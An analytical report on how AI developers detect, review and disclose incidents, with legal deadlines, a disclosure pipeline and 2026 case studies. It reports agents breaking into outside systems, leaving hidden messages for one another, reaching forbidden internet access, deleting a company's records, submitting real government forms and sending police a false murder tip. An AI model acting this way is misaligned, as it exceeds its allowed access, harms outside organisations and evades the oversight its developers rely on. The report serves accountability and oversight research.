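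If the targets do run from when a track is assigned, they exclude the time before that. The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework suggest how long that time can be. OpenAI described them as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If "observed" means "noticed", OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that incident, and no publication target would have shortened that delay.

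The slowest track is for cases involving third parties, where someone outside the company may also need a warning. A long investigation is understandable when several organisations have relevant evidence. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, which would address the complaint about its handling of the Australian breach. But the company decides whether to issue one, and a public notice is a poor way to warn a victim.

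Lawyers are involved indirectly, because OpenAI allows security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations to delay publication of details. A legal obligation is a narrower reason for delay than a legal risk. For example, a data protection law may prevent the company from publishing a victim's customer records, whereas the possibility that a plaintiff will quote the report is only a risk. If OpenAI applies this wording strictly, its lawyers cannot hold back a report merely because it is embarrassing or useful to an opponent.

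Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* similarly asks staff to raise good-faith safety concerns that need further attention. Both routes end inside the company, so they help more when a middle manager has made a mistake than when senior leaders want to keep the finding quiet.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Under that policy, a report can be worth publishing even if the incident meets no statute's definition, which makes the legal check easier in one respect.

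### Safety frameworks and the role of lawyers

Developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous abilities. They set thresholds in advance, such as a model giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, find that the EU's Code and recent US state laws are converging on the use of such policies, and recommend that China require them too.

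The companies' safety frameworks specify who decides how to respond to test results. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the results and makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies approve the company's response when a model reaches a threshold.

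Developers' promises to tell governments vary in strength. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections at the time. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to share information with the authorities if a model that has reached a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company's own assessment of whether existing safeguards are adequate therefore affects whether it tells a government about the model's ability. Neither promise has a deadline in days.

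None of these provisions gives lawyers a formal role. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, addresses its paper on AI incident response to senior managers such as chief AI officers and chief information security officers, to security response teams, and to people responsible for AI rules and policies, but it doesn't list lawyers among the intended readers either.

Lawyers do take part. A company subject to SB 53 needs legal advice before it makes statements about catastrophic risk, and large companies routinely ask lawyers to check sensitive announcements. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers only give advice or can also stop a disclosure. An executive who receives advice can weigh an objection against the victim's need for a warning and disclose anyway. But if the lawyers must approve, they can block a disclosure by not answering, and nobody has to take responsibility for the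 delay.

### From finding to disclosure, step by step

No public document sets out the whole route from a tester's discovery to a public report. The table below reconstructs that route from the federal guidance, the reporting laws and company policies, and separates what those sources document from what is inferred.

| Step | Who acts | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the test and log the finding | Testers and security staff | Federal guidance recommends ways to end agent activity quickly | The tester makes the first log entry |
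| 2. Preserve evidence | Engineers and counsel | Federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs; US courts require preservation when a lawsuit is likely | Engineers copy the logs while counsel issue the litigation hold |
| 3. Score severity | Safety and security leads | Federal guidance recommends a score | These leads assign it |
| 4. Check legal definitions | Counsel, with engineers | Reporting laws define the events | Engineers supply the technical judgments |
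| 5. Assign a deadline owner | Compliance staff | Google describes a central incident role | The role includes legal deadlines |
| 6. Notify affected parties | Security staff | Federal guidance recommends coordination; OpenAI has a procedure for software flaws | The same staff warn victims of break-ins |
| 7. Notify authorities | Compliance staff | Reporting laws set duties and deadlines | Compliance staff file after counsel check the text |
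| 8. Publish | Safety and communications staff | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review cases for publication | Counsel check the text beforehand |
| 9. Record the decision | Compliance staff | Federal guidance recommends after-action reports | The record also covers decisions not to disclose |

The first step, stopping the test, should not need a lawyer. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios and is enforced automatically, so that software can end a test within seconds. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives, after hearing about the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. These recommendations are compatible if software or a tester can stop a single test run at once, while executives decide whether to pause the whole programme and when to resume it.

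A good first log entry records the time, the model, what the tester saw and whom the tester told. It may later be the best evidence of when a reporting deadline started to run, and so of whether a report was on time. The entry should contain only facts. If the tester writes "probably illegal", an opponent may quote the phrase for years, even if counsel decide the next day that it was wrong.

Severity scoring and the legal check can start together because a severity score doesn't settle whether a finding is legally reportable. A severe incident may meet no statutory definition, as the Hugging Face case shows, and an incident with modest harm may still be reportable, for example if a model deceives its developer in a way that suggests much greater danger. A company that sends only its highest-scoring cases to counsel may therefore miss a legal duty. It would be safer for engineers to answer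 a short list of factual questions about every finding: whether anyone was hurt, whether the model reached an outside system, whether it hid anything from its monitors, and whether it touched personal data. If any answer is "yes", they would send the case to counsel, whatever its score.

The deadline owner is one named person who keeps the list of possible reports and the time each is due. Google's *AI Crisis Response*, slides for the NIST workshop, describes the closest documented role. Its holder is the central contact for information about a critical incident, keeps the live record that everyone treats as authoritative, runs the main communication channels and notifies executives. A deadline owner would need the same access to facts. The arrangement works best if the deadline owner can also file a basic report when a reviewer has not answered, and correct it later, because otherwise a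 slow reviewer could make them miss the deadline.

OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers one kind of warning to outsiders, reports of security flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. When a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure. A program manager coordinates the process, keeps the records and deals with the software's maker. OpenAI prefers to use the maker's security email address or a private reporting channel, and avoids public trackers by default.

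This procedure has a technical reviewer and an owner, so it could deliver a warning quickly. But a method designed for reporting flaws may not get attention fast enough after a break-in. A software maker that receives a flaw report may have time to work on a fix, whereas an organisation whose database a model has entered may need to change its passwords that day. OpenAI also used a security email address after the Medicare breach, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. After a break-in, the sender should also phone, and keep trying until a person confirms receipt.

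Steps 6 and 7 have no fixed order. The company should usually notify a victim with an open security hole before it files, but if a legal deadline is an hour away, one person should file while another notifies the victim. The public report normally comes later, when publishing it would no longer expose the victim or reveal an unfixed flaw.

The final record should cover decisions not to report as well as reports. It should list the facts the company had, the laws it considered, who decided and when. An Illinois auditor or the EU's AI Office may ask about the decision a year later, when the engineers have moved to other projects. Without a record, the company would have difficulty showing that it had considered the matter.

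### Why reviews have to run in parallel

Suppose three teams must look at a report before it leaves the company. Security staff check that it reveals no unfixed flaw, lawyers check it against the statutes, and senior managers check that they can stand behind it. Each team needs two days. If the teams work one after another, the total is the sum of the three reviews:

2 + 2 + 2 = 6 days, or 144 hours

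If they start together, the total is the length of the longest review:

max(2, 2, 2) = 2 days, or 48 hours

A 72-hour limit that starts at 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027 expires at 09:00 on Thursday. If three teams each took two days to review a finding, successive reviews would end on Sunday morning, three days late. Parallel reviews would end on Wednesday morning, leaving a day to settle disagreements and file. To meet the deadline with successive reviews, the teams would have to average less than 24 hours each, even with no delays between reviews.

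In practice, reviews are not fully independent, because lawyers cannot apply a definition until engineers tell them what happened. If the engineers need 12 hours to write a one-page statement of facts and the three reviews then start together, the total is 12 + 48 = 60 hours, which leaves 12 hours before the deadline. But if the clock was already running while the tester took 20 hours to report the finding, the total rises to 80 hours and the company misses the deadline, so quick escalation by testers matters as much as quick work by lawyers.

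Parallel review also takes as long as the slowest team. If each of three teams has a 90% chance of finishing within two days, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A company can reduce the risk of delay by deciding in advance which approvals a first report needs. Since the company can amend a state report later, a manager's doubts about the wording are rarely a good reason to miss a deadline.

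The 72 hours include weekends, so if staff learn the facts at 09:00 on Friday, the report is due at 09:00 on Monday. Reviewers who work only on weekdays would need Friday and Monday for their two-day reviews and finish on Monday evening, after the deadline. To meet a 72-hour limit reliably, a developer needs to have on call every weekend a lawyer, an engineer and someone responsible for the deadline.

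## What the incidents and discoveries of 2026 show about timing

In July 2026 two developers had to handle findings over a weekend. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on Sunday 19 July, and on Monday the company told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably behind the break-in there. Anthropic identified three break-ins on Friday 24 July and sent its warnings on the Monday. With weekend staff, Anthropic could have sent them a day or two sooner. But in both cases, most of the time between the break-in and the warning had passed before the developer knew there was anything to review.

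Reporting laws had little effect on when developers disclosed. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Developers mostly chose the timing themselves, so these cases give some idea of how companies behave without a legal deadline.

### The dates

The table lists seven incidents or groups of incidents, followed by three discoveries about cryptography. "Not stated" means that neither the company's account nor the press coverage discussed below gives the date.

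| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | EU notified, date not public | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July for two organisations, by 9 September for the third | Not stated | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August, day not stated | By 9 September | Not stated | 9 September |
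| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Not stated | Early October | Early October (the State Department was the affected party) | 9 October |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 7 or 8 October (the police were the affected party) | 9 October |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' websites | May | Not stated, perhaps late July | Not stated | Not stated | By 19 September |
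| Meta's model in another company's systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | August |
| Weakness in HAWK | Not stated | Same as event | Not stated | Not stated | 28 July |
| Lattice results | Not stated | Same as event | Not stated | By 3 December | 30 November |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Not stated | Same as event | Not stated | Before the public, apparently by 2 December | 5 December, without methods |

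The column for governments has many gaps. A company may have warned a government confidentially and had good reason not to announce it, so a gap does not mean the company told no government.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

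The main complaint about timing is the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By OpenAI's dates it took nine days, from 11 to 20 July, and eight of those came before the alert. Staff then needed about a day to connect the alert with Hugging Face. They found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, contacted the company, and learned that it had already replaced two of those logins during its own response. Legal review could therefore have delayed the private warning by at most a day.

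Earlier warnings make the delay look worse. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated exercise reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's platform. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal software server, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that server. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

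Staff had noticed all this, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The company has found no evidence connecting the May activity to the July break-in, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Keeping the tests switched off after 5 July would probably have prevented the break-in six days later.

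OpenAI did send one outside notice quickly. On 6 July, the day after responders found the compromised server, it reported the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. OpenAI's policy on software flaws covers such reports, but the company seems to have had no equally clear procedure for when an agent takes over one of OpenAI's own servers, an event the October federal guidance would class as a control incident. The company is now defining severity levels that trigger escalation and specifying who decides whether to stop a test or notify affected parties.

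OpenAI's fast warning on 20 July is weak evidence that it generally warns victims fast. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own evidence. They might have traced the attack without help, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. In the Australian Medicare breach, no public announcement put pressure on OpenAI, and it sent a warning 29 days after documenting the incident.

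The public statement also came early. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) shared preliminary findings, saying it wanted to help defenders understand what had happened. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services. The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August. The first statement left out a great deal, but it gave Hugging Face and other defenders some information five weeks before the report.

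OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings of 27 June and 5 July and the decisions about disclosure. It also ended six days before the final alert.

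GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, although California officials placed it below their state's threshold. If the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, the EU report was due on 25 July. The date of the report is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met that deadline. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so at least the content of the report is in dispute.

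Another OpenAI case has the same gap. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents had filled. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Commission did not give the filing date or the legal provision the report was filed under. According to a Reuters report that Hennis cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

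### The break-ins that Anthropic went looking for

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own test transcripts two days later, and by the end of the following day Anthropic had identified three break-ins. If OpenAI had published nothing before its full report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started more than a month later. Early publication therefore helped victims OpenAI had never heard of. A lawyer asked only about OpenAI's legal exposure has no reason to consider that benefit.

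The earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, so at least 85 days passed before Anthropic noticed it. The fourth, from January, went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since April it had run a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this effort missed the tests, especially those that outside partners ran.

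Anthropic sent its warnings within three days of detection, counting the weekend. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so it could have stayed silent for longer with little risk that they would expose it. This makes the case better evidence of a willingness to warn victims than OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face. Anthropic has not said when it reached the third organisation, only that by 9 September it had notified everyone affected.

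Speed affected the explanation of the incidents as well as the count of break-ins. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the tester's equipment was at fault, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and thought the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5 from points within the original test, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed, and said that its wish to disclose promptly had constrained the early analysis.

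The September account also adds that Claude Opus 4.7, which had reached a real company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic may have privately told the company about the deletions earlier, but neither account says so.

All three of these first versions made Anthropic look better than the later ones did, with fewer break-ins, a less worrying cause and less damage. That is too little evidence to show intent, and the company published the corrections itself. But staff who have just discovered their own accident are likely to favour a charitable explanation. A careful reviewer could have approved the dates and the description of what the models did, and cut the sentences about what Claude believed. That would have made the July statement more accurate without delaying it. Waiting for the better analysis would have delayed the victims' warnings by 44 days, to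 9 September.

For the September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and no others of similar or greater severity. Nineteen days after publishing this result, the company discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which it considers much less serious.

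### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic assigned a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

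Slow detection mattered because the behaviour happened again. If anyone had noticed the application in May, Anthropic could have prevented the other 19. By August the company had already publicly disclosed its first three break-ins and begun the internal audit that eventually found the applications. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, dates the audit to July.

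The public dates don't show how much of the remaining delay was detection and how much was escalation and review. Anthropic told US officials in early October, at least a month after the last application. If staff found the applications at the end of September, detection took nearly all of that time. If they found them in August, escalation and review took most of it.

The Philadelphia incident was detected on 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it told the police on 8 October "as soon as our technical review was complete". Press reports put the notice on 7 October and a meeting on 8 October, which may explain the difference.

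The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, but Anthropic had known about it for only nine or ten days.

Even so, a technical review is a weak reason for waiting that long. The police urgently needed to know only that an AI system had invented a tip submitted at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic had to confirm that the form had gone through, but that probably didn't need more than a day or two.

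The delay did little harm because the notification email went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police did not pass the tip on for investigation. But Anthropic could not have learned this from its own logs, so as far as it knew on 28 September, detectives could have been following a false lead.

Anthropic rated the cases it published in October as significantly less severe than the break-ins. The police thought it was serious that an AI system had posed as a person with knowledge of a killing. A company could accept Anthropic's rating and still treat the warning as urgent, because severity scores usually measure harm that has already happened, while the urgency of a warning depends on what may happen before people receive it.

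The company published the visa applications, the false tip and several other cases together on 9 October, a day or two after the police heard. It may have held individual notices until the set was ready, or the reviews may have finished at about the same time. Outsiders would need the date each review ended to tell which. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

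### Google's silence and Meta's missing dates

Google disclosed the May break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them, and they became public in September. Google says its Gemini model stopped each time, according to Bot Mutiny.

Fischer and Presta write that Google delayed disclosure by "nearly two months." They cannot have counted from the test itself, because May to September is at least three months. They probably counted from when Google learned of the break-ins, which would mean Google detected them in late July, around the time of OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements. If so, Google took about two months to detect the break-ins and then stayed publicly silent for almost as long.

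Of the incidents in the table, this one most clearly involved a choice about publication. Google could comment when a reporter called, so unfinished analysis was probably not the only obstacle. No law clearly required a public announcement, and the company may have wanted to protect the three businesses from attention. But it could have published without naming them, as Anthropic did in July.

It is also unclear when Google warned the three businesses, and the publication date alone does not settle this. If Google warned them promptly, its public silence may have done them little harm, although other developers lost a chance to check their own tests. If it did not, the businesses went without information they needed to secure their websites.

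Even less is known about Meta. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. CNN covered one case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Without dates for the break-in, its detection or the warning, nobody outside Meta can say what caused any delay.

### Discoveries in cryptography

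When a model finds a weakness in a widely used encryption method, billions of users may be affected. The developer cannot warn them all privately, and a public warning also reaches anyone who wants to exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI handled three such discoveries in different ways.

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

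Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish on 28 July without exposing any users. The designers withdrew their proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They may have had advance notice or been able to check the attack within a day. Either way, early publication was useful because it stopped a flawed design from becoming a standard.

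The lattice results were more delicate. Lattice cryptography, the basis of the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, relies on geometric problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows with the size of the problem far more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers rely on.

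The attack does not break the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though readers could easily have thought it did. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reported this finding in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. Its assessment is dated November and the papers came out on 30 November, so the panel almost certainly saw the results before the public did. On 3 December NIST said that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

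Showing the papers to outside experts first presumably delayed publication, though Anthropic has not said by how long. It also gave the public an independent judgement along with the alarming news. After the July break-ins, by contrast, Anthropic's own mistaken explanation went uncorrected for almost six weeks. An attack that requires a powerful quantum computer leaves more time for review, but three organisations needed a warning about the break-ins within days, so experts could not have taken as long to review them.

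The third discovery concerns cryptography that now protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of it. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards are unaffected. Both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

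The US government had apparently heard about the discovery by 2 December, when the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Governments thus had at least three days, and possibly much longer, to prepare before the companies spoke publicly.

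The case for this order is strong. Replacing the internet's cryptography is slow, so publishing the methods would help attackers long before most users could protect themselves. The companies withheld the methods but disclosed what people need to know in order to act, which is that they should switch sooner.

It has drawbacks, though. Organisations do not know which of their systems are weak, so they cannot fix the most exposed ones first, and people are left to guess. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply amid the news. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. In their own statement, the companies gave no such reassurance about any named algorithm in current use.

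Withholding the methods may not work for long either. Two companies independently found weaknesses, so a third developer with a similar model could probably find them too, especially now that it knows they exist. The companies have given people time to switch, but cannot know how much.

The delay in this case was a choice about publication, but outsiders cannot tell who made it. The companies may have decided on their own to withhold the methods, their lawyers may have insisted on it, or the government may have asked for it.

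### How much delay could lawyers have caused?

The companies' accounts do not give the dates when a lawyer first saw any of these findings or approved a notice. But legal review before disclosure cannot have delayed the first warning by more than the time between detection and that warning. The table shows this upper limit for four cases, including the Australian breach.

| Case | Event to first warning | Part after detection | Share |
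|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 11% |
| Anthropic's April break-in | At least 88 days | 3 days | About 3% or less |
| Philadelphia police | 81 days | 9 days | 11% |
| Services Australia | 83 days | 29 days | 35% |

(For Philadelphia the table uses the earlier notice date, 7 October. For Australia, detection means the date by which OpenAI's security team had documented the breach.)

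The lawyers' true share is probably smaller, since the same days include escalation and engineering work. In the first three cases, better monitoring would have saved far more time than faster legal review. The Australian case is different because 29 days is a long time to leave an affected agency without a warning, even though most of the delay there also came before the security team had documented the breach.

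These limits apply only to the first private warning. Lawyers had more room to delay publication, perhaps two months in Google's case. They could also have affected what a notice contained without delaying it. OpenAI's technical report names Hugging Face and JFrog but calls another affected service "Organization 1". The service may have asked for anonymity, a contract may have required it, or a lawyer may have thought it safer.

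That report is unusual in mentioning lawyers. It describes outside counsel as key partners in the response, along with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies in the data breach cases described their security firms in similar terms when they claimed privilege. OpenAI also published a timeline of the attack that is accurate to the minute. Facts are not privileged, so CrowdStrike's analysis for the lawyers could still be confidential. It is not public whether CrowdStrike wrote a separate report for them.

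Lawyers may also have sped up some disclosures. If OpenAI's lawyers knew that Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server's name in its evidence, they might well have advised OpenAI to disclose first. But the dates are also consistent with executives overruling lawyers who urged caution.

These cases may also give too favorable a picture of lawyers' role, because neither table can include findings that companies kept secret. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. The AI Office could ask OpenAI when its lawyers became involved in the Hugging Face incident, but it might not publish the answer.

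## Outside evaluators, staff who speak and the limits of company review

A company's lawyers can hold back the company's own reports, but they have less power over an outside evaluator who has read the same logs or an employee who thinks the company is breaking the law. For evaluators, most of the rules come from the agreement that gives them access. Employees also promise confidentiality, but California, US federal and EU laws let them take some findings to the authorities without asking the company first.

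### What a company may check in an evaluator's report

Evaluators need to see things that a company keeps private, and in return the company usually wants some control over what they publish. That control can include several different powers:

| Company's power | Good reason for it | How the company could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual errors | The company knows its own systems best | Press the evaluator to adopt its interpretation |
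| Remove security details and personal data | Attackers could use them, and victims have a right to privacy | Call an embarrassing fact a security risk |
| Remove commercial secrets | Rivals could copy them | Take out the evidence that readers need |
| Limit what the evaluator examines | Access costs staff time and exposes secrets | Keep the evaluator away from the worst failures |
| Approve the conclusions | None, if the evaluator is meant to be independent | Block an unfavourable verdict |

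An accuracy check helps both sides. Engineers may know that a set of logs is incomplete or that a test used an old version of a model. The evaluator can fix such mistakes and still reject the company's interpretation of the results. A security check also does not change the evaluator's conclusions, as long as the evaluator can tell readers that information has been left out.

Readers may not notice a limit on scope, such as the one-week window that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face break-in.

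It also matters whether evidence is published or withheld when a company doesn't respond. For a study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR would publish. When each item needs the company's approval, the company can keep one out by not answering, whereas a company with only a right to redact has to act before a deadline and can be asked for a reason.

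### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators would see that material and publish their results. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

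METR published an assessment three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

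METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says its publication terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The terms also let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

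That reason could be about safety, since faster rivals might make AI development more dangerous, or about protecting Anthropic's lead two weeks before it sold shares to the public. The same redaction would serve both purposes, so outsiders cannot tell them apart. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot use the table to check METR's reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, and other experts might have read it differently.

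Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. AI evaluators have to rely much more on judgement than financial auditors, who can apply accounting standards that other people have tested. The field cannot develop good standards if the evidence behind those judgements stays secret.

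METR's access still brought out information that Anthropic had not published. In its public report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

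The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at a doubling. A lawyer checking only whether the public sentence was literally defensible might well have approved it, while an evaluator could see that it left out the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could presumably have redacted the private wording that supported this criticism, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

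### Redacted evidence and omitted evidence

An evaluator can also check the redactions in a company's own report. For an October 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined five redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made four to protect intellectual property, though METR noted that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

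This is a good method because someone who has seen the hidden text checks the stated reason for hiding it. It worked well with five short passages. It is less reassuring when the company removes most of the important evidence, because the public then cannot check the result, even if the redactions are fully justified.

The method also fails if the company leaves evidence out of its report altogether, and readers cannot see such an omission as they can a redaction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The review shows that METR could publish an unfavourable verdict, but the February report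 also relied on internal tests and monitoring data that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to exclude that evidence.

### What confidentiality protects

Evaluators have their own reasons for secrecy, since each one that holds a developer's secrets is another place from which someone could steal them. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR credential for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved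 know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

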